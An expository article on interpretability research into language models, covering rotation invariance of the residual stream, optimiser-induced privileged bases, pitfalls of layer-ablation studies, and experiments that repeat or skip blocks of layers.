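Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) divides the stream by a number that depends only on its length. A rotation Q preserves length, so RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x). Real models then multiply each dimension by its own learned gain, which does treat dimensions differently. *QuaRot* (2024) folds these gains into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this subtraction can also be folded into neighbouring matrices.

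Engineers use this freedom to compress models. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves the invariance and uses it to shrink models by deleting rows and columns of their matrices. *QuaRot* uses rotation to remove outliers before storing numbers in four bits. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the invariance is exact only if every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream is rotated together.

A two-dimensional example shows how rotation affects the importance of each dimension. Suppose the stream is (10, 1) and the read-out computes a token's score with the weights (1, −0.1). The score is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. Rotating both the stream and the read-out weights by 45 degrees turns each pair (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

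| | Original | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (10, 1) | (6.36, 7.78) |
| Read-out weights | (1, −0.1) | (0.78, 0.64) |
| Score | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Score without dimension 1 | −0.1 | 4.95 |
| Score without dimension 2 | 10.0 | 4.95 |

Before the rotation, dimension 1 supplies nearly the whole score, and removing dimension 2 changes it by only 0.1. After the rotation, removing either dimension halves the score. The two versions give the same output for every input, so the unevenness comes from the choice of coordinates rather than from what the model computes.

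In a real model the effect can be much larger. A random rotation typically spreads a single value over all d dimensions, leaving about 1/√d of its size in each. Llama 2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the massive activation of 2,622 would become values of around 41.

### Why training favours some coordinates

If all rotated versions work equally well, training should not concentrate large values in a few coordinates. Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest entries in a list are, to see how far a 200-million-parameter model departs from this expectation. A random direction in a space with many dimensions has a kurtosis of about 3. If one of the model's 1,280 dimensions had a huge value and the rest were close to zero, the kurtosis would be about 1,280.

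The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the stream, so the extreme values were aligned with the coordinates. Theorists call coordinates that stand out in this way a privileged basis.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike left the extremes in place. They also considered rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, but rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the extremes vanished from the stream and appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. When every reading and writing step had its own rotation, the extremes almost disappeared. Both kinds of model performed as well as the original, so the alignment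 seems to be a side effect of training that the model doesn't need.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters. Unlike simple gradient descent, Adam divides each parameter's movement by the typical size of its recent slopes, so parameters with large and small slopes move by similar amounts.

For example, if two parameters have slopes of 3 and 1, gradient descent moves them by (3, 1) and Adam's first step moves them by (1, 1), ignoring the step size and the minus sign. If the parameters are rotated by 45 degrees, the slopes become (1.41, 2.83), and Adam moves by (1, 1) in the rotated coordinates. In the original coordinates, that step is (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from (1, 1). Gradient descent would give (3, 1) either way. Adam's path therefore depends on the coordinates in which developers store the weights.

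Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam caused the privileged basis, and they suggested comparing it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simple rule applied to small batches of text. Caples and Neuhaus made that comparison in the forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. Caples reports that the model trained with SGD had no privileged basis. He expects that switching to SGD after training with Adam would not remove one, since SGD does not favour or disfavour any coordinates. He says it is still unclear how Adam's separate treatment of each coordinate leads features to line up with the coordinates.

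Adam's settings also affect the size of massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied how long past gradients influence Adam's updates, the largest value in the stream ranged from 1,855 to 3,818. This doesn't show that Adam creates them, and Elhage and colleagues studied the smaller kind of outlier. The rescaling explains why huge values are useful to the model, and Adam may be the reason large values line up with coordinates.

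### From an important dimension to a mechanism

Rotating the stream does not change how much damage removing a layer does, and each MLP neuron still receives the same input and produces the same output. Directions are also preserved if the researcher rotates them with the stream. But a super weight is no longer a single number, because it connects one neuron to one dimension, and the rotation spreads that connection over thousands of weights.

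The mechanisms behind the huge values are therefore real, but they aren't tied to particular coordinates. In a rotated copy of Llama 3.2-1B, the trigger found by Mao and colleagues would be a direction instead of dimension 894, and the MLP would respond to it in the same way. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) describes the trigger for unusually large token streams as the direction most amplified by a matrix that approximates the layer's operations.

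Absorbing unused attention is a function in Cummins's sense because it helps explain how attention works. Researchers established this function by tracing the values through the layers and changing the design, not by ablating dimensions one at a time. Dimensions with low scores are no easier to interpret, because an important direction may be spread over many of them. A model may also pack more features into the stream than the stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

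*Sculpting Large Language Models* claims that embedding dimensions "are not equal". This could therefore be true of a trained model but false of a rotated copy that gives identical answers. Repeating the ablations after several random rotations would show how much of the unevenness depends on the original coordinates. This test would not find the coordinates that most clearly distinguish the model's separate parts, if it has any, so a search for modules also has to consider rotated subspaces.

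## What uneven importance can and cannot show

A model's importance profile can be very uneven even if none of its layers is specialised, and flat even if every layer does a different job. Three invented systems show why. Each gets separate scores on two tasks, P and Q.

- System A has three layers, which add 6, 1 and 1 to the score on both tasks.
- System B has two layers. One adds 4 to the score on P and nothing on Q, while the other adds 4 on Q and nothing on P.
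- System C also has two layers. Either can supply the full score of 4 on both tasks, and having both adds nothing more.

The table shows what each system loses when a researcher removes layers.

| System | Layer removed | Loss on P | Loss on Q | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A | Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | First | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | Second | 0 | 4 | 2 |
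| C | First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

System A has the most uneven profile, but its layers all do the same job and differ only in how much they contribute. System B's average profile is flat, although its two layers do completely separate parts of the work. In system C, removing either layer alone doesn't change the score, but removing both reduces it from 4 to 0. The interaction between the layers is 4 − (0 + 0) = 4, which is as large as the whole score.

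Uneven importance is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to have organised parts. Only the weakest of the five claims about structure, that parts differ in importance, holds for system A. In system B, the average profile shows no such difference, yet the stronger claim that parts are specialised holds.

The choice of test questions can also make one system look like another. If nine in ten questions came from task P, system B's average losses would be 3.6 and 0.4, and its profile would look more uneven than system A's.

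### How much an uneven profile should count

The invented systems show what is possible, but not how likely it is. To judge how far a result should change our opinion of a claim, we can use odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The table applies this to the claim that some of a model's layers are specialised, starting from a probability of 50%. All the probabilities are invented.

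| Result | Probability if some layers are specialised | Probability if none are | Likelihood ratio | Probability of specialisation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven profile | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Flat profile | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Predicted difference between matched tasks | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 95% |
| No such difference | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 38% |

An uneven profile of layer importance is very weak evidence of organised structure, because layer position, the growth of the residual stream and compensation by other layers make most profiles uneven anyway. A difference between two well-matched tasks is much stronger evidence if researchers predicted it, because it would seldom appear by chance. Failing to find the predicted difference is weaker evidence against organised structure, because the researchers may have predicted the wrong layer.

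The ratio also depends on the profile, and is higher for a sharp peak well inside the model, like the one at layer 23 of Qwen 2.5-7B, than for a steady decline with depth. But system A could also have its large layer in the middle, so even a sharp peak doesn't show that a layer is specialised.

### A machine whose parts are known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested methods from brain research on a machine that engineers fully understand. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated copy to run video games.

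Jonas and Kording removed transistors from the simulation one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped either one or two of the games.

The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor", as someone who didn't know how it worked might. For example, suppose a transistor matters only when an addition carries a digit into the highest place. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does such an addition while starting up, only Donkey Kong will fail without the transistor. A fourth game that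 needed the same addition would also fail.

This transistor would still count as specialised, but it would be a mistake to describe its function in terms of the tasks the researchers happened to choose. Similarly, a layer that matters for mathematics but not for history questions could be doing something that mathematics often requires, such as keeping track of a list, and it might matter just as much for a recipe.

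The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing are also hard to interpret. The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so Jonas and Kording tested only whether each game started. A transistor needed only later in a game would have seemed to do nothing.

Their other methods also found plenty of structure. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five they show was directly related to brightness. Another analysis reduced the activity of the whole chip to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But none of these methods recovered the description of a processor that engineering students learn: it repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers.

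*Causal Abstraction* (2023) helps explain why removing parts reveals so little. It represents an ablation study as a causal model with three variables: the input, the output and a switch that turns the part on or off. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise distinguishes the causal importance of components, which ablation measures, from the causal relationships between them. The 3,510 on-off results therefore don't show what passes from one transistor to the next.

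Jonas and Kording think their experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. They accept that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. A layer of a language model is also a large piece, so removing it could show where an ability depends on the model's weights, but the layer may carry out many operations at once.

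The comparison with a processor has limits. Nearly half of the chip's transistors are individually essential, whereas *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that neural networks usually get worse gradually as they lose parts, and that single neurons often carry information about several concepts, which makes ablation harder to interpret. The chip should have been easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor and behaves identically on every run.

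### A mathematics effect that came from spaces

Choosing tasks that differ in only one respect is also hard when researchers compare whole layers. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined an apparent sign that early layers specialise in mathematics. The study compared GSM8K's written solutions to mathematics problems with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

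They disturbed either the first third or the last third of a model's layers. After each layer in the chosen third, they moved the residual stream a fifth of the way towards an average:

new stream = 0.8 × h + 0.2 × g

Here h is the stream leaving the layer, and g is the average stream at the same layer and position over texts from the same collection. The damage is the resulting fall in the share of correct predictions. They then calculated a difference of differences:

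interaction = (early damage on mathematics − early damage on prose) − (late damage on mathematics − late damage on prose)

Suppose that disturbing early layers lowers performance by 0.10 on mathematics and 0.06 on prose, while disturbing late layers lowers it by 0.05 and 0.04. The extra harm to mathematics is 0.04 in early layers and 0.01 in late layers, so the interaction is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Comparing mathematics with prose removes any added importance of early layers that is the same for all texts, and comparing early with late layers removes any fragility of mathematics that is the same wherever the damage occurs. A positive interaction therefore seems to show that early layers are especially important for mathematics.

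Li and colleagues found a positive interaction in all five models they tested. For three of the models, they also calculated the interaction separately for each type of token the model had to predict.

| Tokens to predict | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace | +0.518 | +0.821 | +0.715 |
| Content words | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
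| Numbers | −0.018 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 | −0.198 | −0.035 |
| Function words, such as "the" | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

The positive effect came entirely from whitespace, meaning spaces and line breaks that form tokens of their own. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen, these made up 8.1% of the tokens to predict in GSM8K and 2.5% in Wikitext. Without these tokens, the interaction was negative in all three models.

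A small share of tokens can outweigh the rest if the effect on them is large enough. In the two collections combined, 5.3% of Qwen's tokens were whitespace, and these contribute 0.053 × 0.518 = +0.027 to the total. The other types contribute −0.023, so the total is slightly positive. The overall figure of +0.025 is higher than this total mainly because mathematics contains more whitespace than the combined collection.

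The apparent early-layer effect didn't even come from damage to early layers. For whitespace in Qwen, the calculation is:

interaction = (−0.101) − (−0.619) = +0.518

Both differences are negative because the disturbance raised the model's accuracy on whitespace, especially in mathematics. Across the three models, disturbing the late layers raised accuracy on GSM8K whitespace from about 0.02 to between 0.79 and 0.95. After the disturbance, Qwen predicted a single space at 70% of all positions in GSM8K, whatever the correct token was, so it was right whenever a space was correct. The models had not become better at judging where spaces belong. On Wikitext, Qwen's most common prediction was "and".

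The negative interaction for the remaining tokens is no better evidence that late layers are specialised for mathematics. A model that predicts a space at most positions in GSM8K will get most other tokens there wrong, which increases the late-layer damage on mathematics and lowers the interaction.

Li and colleagues also scored predictions in an unusual way. They compared the model's prediction of the next token with the token three places ahead, which is why accuracy on whitespace was so low to begin with. When they scored predictions against the actual next token, the whitespace interaction was still positive in Llama and Gemma (+0.208 and +0.231) but negative in Qwen (−0.149). The study shows that the mixture of tokens can create a false sign of specialisation, but its largest numbers come from a measurement that few other researchers would use.

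Within that setting, the result held in every quarter of the texts and both near and far from the final answer. Li and colleagues also compared other pairs of text collections and rated each pair's risk of a false effect in advance, using only counts of tokens and their lengths. Across the pairs they rated as medium or high risk, including the original pair, they found 14 positive interactions, all of which became negative when they excluded whitespace.

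Repeating the test on other models didn't reveal the problem, because the same texts contain similar proportions of whitespace whichever model processes them. A pattern that recurs in many models may therefore come from a property of the shared test.

### Tasks with different starting accuracy

Li and colleagues found another false effect when they scored actual next-token predictions and moved the stream towards its value in another text rather than towards an average. Content words had a small positive interaction, between +0.009 and +0.015 in five models. The intact models predicted a larger share of these words correctly in mathematics than in prose, so more correct predictions could be lost in mathematics.

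An invented example shows how this produces an interaction. Suppose an intact model gets 60% of words right in mathematics and 40% in prose. In both, disturbing early layers removes half of the correct predictions, and disturbing late layers removes a quarter.

| | Mathematics | Prose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early damage | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Late damage | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The interaction is 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05, although neither group of layers treats mathematics differently. Li and colleagues separated the words the intact model had predicted correctly from those it hadn't, and gave the two sets of words the same weight in both collections. The interaction then fell to between −0.003 and +0.003, and none of these values was distinguishable from zero.

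These findings apply most directly to studies that average next-token predictions over ordinary text. Nepal and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics problems, so a model that wrote spaces everywhere would have scored badly.

### The choice of replacement

An ablation result also depends on what researchers put in place of a layer's output. Suppose a layer's output is a single number that averages 10 over all texts, 12 over mathematical texts and 8 over prose. The output is 13 for one mathematical text.

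| Replacement | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −13 |
| Average over all texts | 10 | −3 |
| Average over mathematical texts | 12 | −1 |
| Value from another mathematical text | 11 | −2 |
| Value from a prose text | 7 | −6 |

Replacing a layer's output with zero removes its constant part along with the rest, while replacing it with an average over all texts preserves that part. An average over mathematical texts also preserves whatever the layer adds for all of them. If the layer helps with mathematics by adding an extra 2 to its output for every mathematical text, this average leaves that contribution in place. Li and colleagues averaged within each collection, so their main experiment could have missed such a contribution. Using the layer's output from another text tests whether the model needs information about the particular text it is reading, but it also supplies information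 that is wrong for that text.

The choice can reverse a conclusion. These are Li and colleagues' interactions for content words, with predictions scored against the actual next token:

| Stream moved a fifth of the way towards | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | −0.093 | −0.206 | −0.116 |
| Its value in another text | +0.011 | +0.012 | +0.009 |

The comparisons used the same layers, models and text collections, but different numbers of texts. Without further checks, the results from using averages as replacements suggest that late layers matter more for mathematics, while the results from using values from other texts suggest that early layers do. Researchers should therefore be suspicious of a claim about a layer's role if it holds for only one replacement, unless they can explain why the others produced different results.

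### Layers a model needs and layers that change

Researchers also use "importance" for different properties. A layer may be important because the trained model fails without it, or because it changes a great deal when developers train the model further. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, call these properties necessity and plasticity:

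necessity of layer ℓ = loss with layer ℓ bypassed − loss of the intact model

plasticity of layer ℓ = |ΔW_ℓ|

ΔW_ℓ is the change in the layer's weights during fine-tuning, and its size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Abbes and colleagues mainly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small addition to each one, the product of two much thinner matrices.

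They ranked each model's layers by necessity and by plasticity on ten tasks and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of layers, and d is the difference between a layer's two ranks. Suppose four layers rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 for necessity and 3, 4, 2 and 1 for plasticity. The squared differences are 4, 4, 1 and 9, which sum to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. This negative correlation means that the more necessary layers tend to change less.

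Abbes and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba, a state-space model. A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, whereas a transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens. The table shows the average correlation for some of the models. The last column gives the first layer's share of the total necessity score.

| Model | Correlation | Correlation without the first layer | First layer's share of necessity |
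|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | −0.74 | −0.69 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −0.62 | −0.59 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | +0.01 | +0.05 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | −0.24 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.07 | +0.10 | 60% |
| Mamba-130M | +0.22 | +0.22 | 30% |
| Mamba-2.8B | +0.28 | +0.29 | 7% |

All eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters had a negative correlation, and all four models in the main Mamba series had a positive one. In Qwen3-8B, the first layer accounts for most of the necessity, while fine-tuning mainly changes the last eight of the 36 layers. Whether a researcher would call the start or the end of this model important therefore depends on which measure they use.

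The sign of the correlation stayed the same in several checks. Leaving out the first layer brought the correlation closer to zero in most of the smaller transformers but never made it positive. Abbes and colleagues also fine-tuned all the parameters of 13 models, without LoRA, and the correlation kept its sign in all of them. Dividing each layer's change by the size of its original weights didn't alter the overall pattern.

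Another check used Zamba2, a hybrid with 45 Mamba layers and nine layers that include attention. Those nine make up 16.7% of the layers and received 36.3% of the LoRA changes, but accounted for only 10.4% of the necessity. So the two measures also give different results within a single model, although the study tested only one hybrid.

The contrast between the two families has several exceptions. The correlation between necessity and plasticity is very weak for Qwen3-14B and close to zero for the two largest transformers. For Falcon-Mamba-7B, a Mamba model from outside the main series, it is −0.02. In Qwen3-8B, Abbes and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 for the whole model but +0.15 for the MLPs alone. In Llama 3.1-8B, the correlation stayed negative for both attention and MLPs.

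The positive results for Mamba are also weak. The correlation between two random rankings of 24 layers averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√23, or about 0.21, so +0.22 on one task would not be surprising. Averaging over ten tasks helps only to the extent that their rankings vary independently. The evidence from RWKV, another model that keeps a running summary, is stronger, with a correlation of +0.54 over 32 layers.

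Abbes and colleagues attribute the pattern in transformers largely to the position of the layers. Bypassing an early layer affects every layer after it, while changing a late layer can alter the output without affecting much else. If this is right, the two opposite profiles mostly reflect the layers' positions rather than their functions.

Their explanation for Mamba is less convincing. They argue that every Mamba layer reads the current token directly, so no layer has the special role of introducing it. But transformer layers can also read the token's embedding, which stays in the residual stream. Abbes and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a good test of their theory, which is to feed the embedding into every layer of a transformer and see whether the negative correlation disappears.

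To test whether the difference matters in practice, they fine-tuned a model on one task and then another, changing either its most plastic or its least plastic layers both times, and measured how much perplexity on the first task rose.

| | Most plastic layers | Least plastic layers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 3.24 times | 2.33 times |
| State-space models | 2.11 times | 2.00 times |

Changing the most plastic layers made transformers forget more, perhaps because both tasks altered the same few layers. Much of the gap comes from Qwen3-0.6B, which had a ratio of 6.83 for the most plastic layers and 2.67 for the least plastic. The other four transformers had ratios of 2.66 to 2.86 and 2.18 to 2.57, respectively. Transformers also learned the first task less well when the least plastic layers were changed, although Abbes and colleagues argue that this difference was too small to explain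 the result.

The dominance of the first layer can hide specialisation in the others. In Qwen3-1.7B, the first layer accounts for 94% of the necessity, and the profiles for all ten tasks have a cosine similarity of 1.000 to three decimal places. This does not establish that the tasks use the same layers, because the similarity depends mostly on the first layer. For example, if three layers have necessity scores of (94, 6, 0) on one task and (94, 0, 6) on another, the cosine similarity is 0.996, even though the second and third layers are each needed for only one of the tasks. Comparing the layers one by one, or leaving out the first, would make such differences easier to see.

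### A sound test using layer asymmetries

Differences between layers can still be part of a good test for organised structure if researchers rule out other causes of those differences. Such a test would have seven parts.

1. **Predictions fixed in advance.** Researchers explore one set of models and texts, write down what they expect to find, and test it on another set. For example, they might predict that removing layer 12 will lower accuracy by at least 20 points on arithmetic and by less than 5 on sorting words. A table of 32 layers and ten tasks has 320 entries, of which about 16 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

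2. **Several seeds.** Researchers train the same design from different random starting numbers, called seeds. Fine-tuned versions of one model don't count as separate seeds.

3. **Null models.** An untrained network can reveal patterns such as the correlation of −1/2 between successive weight changes. For ablation damage, researchers can instead train a network on text with its words in random order. They can also shuffle the task labels of the test questions, which shows how much apparent specialisation arises by chance.

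4. **Matched tasks and tokens.** The tasks should have the same answer format and length, similar proportions of each type of token, and similar accuracy in the intact model. Researchers can then report results separately for each type of token and for questions the intact model answered correctly.

5. **Several types of ablation.** These should include at least zero, an average over all the tasks, and values from other texts.

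6. **A table of layers by tasks.** A single average profile can't distinguish system A from system B, so researchers need the damage for every layer on every task.

7. **Pairwise ablation.** Removing layers two at a time can reveal substitutes like those in system C. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. With ten tasks, three types of ablation and five seeds, that makes 74,400 measurements, so researchers may have to begin with small models.

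To find specialisation in the table of layers by tasks, researchers can extend Li and colleagues' difference of differences to all the entries:

specific damage = damage − layer average − task average + overall average

For the first layer of system B, this gives 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 = +2 on task P and 0 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −2 on task Q. In system A, the specific damage is zero everywhere. The formula removes a layer's general importance and a task's general fragility, but the tasks still need similar starting accuracy. Otherwise, the false effect in the 60% and 40% example would reappear.

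The possible results bear on different claims about structure:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The profile is uneven in one model | Claim 1: parts differ in importance |
| The same profile appears in null models | Claim 1, with position or design as the likely cause |
| The profile recurs across seeds and differs from the null models | Claim 2: differences recur and depend on what the model learned |
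| Specific damage persists with matched tasks and different ablations, and recurs across seeds | Claims 2 and 3: parts are specialised |
| Specific damage disappears after matching tokens or accuracy | Claim 1 at most |
| Specific damage changes sign with the type of ablation | No claim about the layer's role until researchers explain the change |
| Pairs of layers form groups with strong interactions inside and weak ones outside | Claim 4: parts are separable |
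| Many pairs interact strongly but form no groups | Overlap or substitution between layers, and evidence against claim 4 at this level |
| An account of how the layers interact correctly predicts behaviour on new inputs and after new damage | Claim 5: interactions explain behaviour |

A flat average profile would count against claim 1 for the chosen measure, but it would leave claims 3 to 5 open.

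For claim 4, researchers must compare the groups they find with those found in shuffled tables, because a search for the best grouping will find some groups even in random numbers. Tests on pairs of layers can also miss larger sets of substitutes, because if any one of three layers is enough, removing two does no harm.

Claim 5 requires an account that describes what each layer computes and passes on, as an engineer's account of the microprocessor does, and then predicts the effect of changing that information. Accurately predicting which layers will matter is not enough, because a researcher could correctly predict that removing the first layer of system B will spoil task P without knowing anything about how that layer performs it.

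## Repeating and skipping blocks of layers

Removing a layer shows what a model loses without it. Running several layers a second time tests whether neighbouring layers work together as a unit. If they do, repeating the whole unit should have a different effect from repeating part of it.

A method for finding square roots illustrates this. To find √2, start with a guess x, divide 2 by it, and take the average of x and 2/x as the next guess. Suppose layer A computes y = 2/x, and layer B replaces x with the average of x and y. With a first guess of 1, the layers give these results:

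| Order of layers | Final guess | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.500 | 0.086 |
| A, B, A, B | 1.417 | 0.002 |
| A, A, B | 1.500 | 0.086 |
| A, B, B | 1.750 | 0.336 |

Repeating the pair improves the answer, repeating A alone changes nothing, and repeating B alone makes it worse. If each layer instead carried out the whole method, two layers would reach 1.417, and repeating either one would reduce the error further. So if a model's layers all refine one estimate, repeating a single layer should help, and each further repeat should help less.

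### A leaderboard win without training

In 2024, David Noel Ng, who experiments with language models on his own computers, repeated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. Ng (2026) reports in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* that the enlarged model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. He had chosen which layers to repeat using only hard mathematics questions and EQ-Bench, a test about emotions in social situations, so he had not fitted his choice to the leaderboard's own tests.

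Repeating a single layer almost never helped in that model. Ng concluded that the middle layers form circuits, meaning units of several layers that have to run as a whole. He compares repeating one layer to repeating one step of a seven-step recipe. If he is right, training gives a model something like organs, and he refers to the model's "functional anatomy".

His later experiments on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, give less support to this idea. He tried every possible block on 16 mathematics questions and 16 EQ-Bench scenarios, and also searched for combinations of blocks. He then measured 397 promising arrangements again on 120 mathematics questions and 139 scenarios. Only four of them offered the best improvement for their size:

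| Layers repeated | Extra layers | Gain in mathematics | Gain on EQ-Bench | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 | 0.118 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.129 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gives 87% of the gain from repeating the eight-layer block. Ng takes the table as evidence for a small circuit around layers 30–34, but if those layers had to run as a unit, repeating just one of them should have helped little. Large gains from one layer and small gains from its neighbours fit refinement better.

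The small test sets also gave unreliable results. On the 16 scenarios, Ng ran single layers up to eight times, but the EQ-Bench score never rose by more than 0.013. On the 139 scenarios, repeating layer 33 once raised the score by 0.095. The best block on the small sets improved the mathematics score by 0.12, over four times the highest gain in the table, although the two sets also contained different mixtures of questions.

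### Where the useful blocks are

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) proposed a way to find useful blocks without testing them all. The method runs a few texts through the intact model and records how much each layer changes the residual stream. It looks for "stability circuits", where the size of the changes becomes steady from layer to layer, and "magnitude circuits", where the changes are unusually large. In all nine models, the highest-scoring stability circuit was near the start and the highest-scoring magnitude circuit was at the end, whereas Ng found his blocks in the middle.

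The scoring method guarantees part of this result. It rescales the stability and magnitude scores so that the top block on each gets 1, then ranks blocks by the higher of their two scores. Every model therefore has a leading block of each type, even if that block does nothing special. The changes near the end could also be large because the last layers are next to the read-out.

Panuganti tested some of the blocks by repeating them. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, repeating a three-layer block that starts at layer 2 raised the score on a small set of reasoning questions from 29.4% to 70.6%, but extending the block to five layers dropped the score to 5.9 points below the original. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeating a block that starts at layer 3 left the reasoning score at 100%, while repeating one that starts at layer 8 lowered it to 94.1%.

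All these scores are multiples of 1/17, so the test probably had 17 questions. The drop from 100% to 94.1% would then be one question, which is very weak evidence of a sharp boundary. The contrast in Mistral is larger, at eight questions, but it involves the best of 12 arrangements. Panuganti also claims that moving a block by one layer can remove the benefit. The tests on these two models moved the block five layers at a time, so they can't show this.

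On a broader test with 250 questions, repeating a block helped small models but not the two larger ones:

| Model | Parameters | Original score | Score with repeated block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% |
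| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% |

Mistral's gain of 41.2 points became a loss of 5.6. Panuganti suggests that repetition strengthens reasoning but disrupts broader skills such as following instructions. A simpler explanation is that the first result was mostly luck. With 250 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so the losses and most of the gains could also be due to chance, though TinyLlama's ten-point gain is less likely to be.

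Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, mapped the blocks of Qwen3-8B more thoroughly. They repeated or removed every run of consecutive layers and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also compared the token probabilities that the model would produce from the stream after each layer. Both measurements showed boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Repeating or skipping a block that crossed layer 6 made accuracy collapse. The layers after 25 produced similar probabilities, and skipping them did little harm. The best block to repeat was layers 18–22.

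CircuitProbe had placed Qwen3-8B's circuits at layers 8–10 and 33–35. Panuganti did not repeat those blocks, so the two studies don't contradict each other directly, but they would lead an engineer to repeat different layers. Westerhoff and colleagues describe their maps as correlational, since the maps cover one model and one test. Their experiments on mathematics provide some further support, as the most successful changes to Qwen3-8B also avoided the areas around layers 6 and 25.

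### A shared format in the middle layers

A boundary at layer 6 could mark a change in the format of the residual stream rather than the edge of a unit that does a particular job. If so, a layer after the boundary could use the output of any other layer that writes in the new format, but not a stream still in the earlier one. Repeating or removing many of the middle blocks would then do little damage, whatever their layers compute.

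Ng proposed this explanation and tested it on Qwen3.5-27B. He used a sentence about photosynthesis and a line of verse about moonlight, each in English and Chinese, and compared the residual streams at every layer. The average cosine similarity was 0.920 for the same content in different languages and 0.882 for different content in the same language. From about layer 10 to layer 50, streams with the same content were more similar than streams in the same language, and this range largely coincided with the layers that he could repeat with benefit.

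Four short texts are a very small sample, and one step of the analysis exaggerates the contrast. Ng subtracted the average of the four streams at each layer to remove what they had in common. He takes the resulting negative similarities as a sign that the model actively separates content from language. But four vectors of equal length that sum to zero must have an average cosine of −1/3, so some pairs would have become negative in any model. The similarities before subtraction don't have this problem.

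Changing the order of layers also tests whether they share a format. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) examined models with layers skipped, reordered or run in parallel. In Westerhoff and colleagues' summary, the middle layers share one representation space, while the first and last layers are distinct. This agrees with Lad and colleagues' finding that models usually still work when middle layers are removed or swapped.

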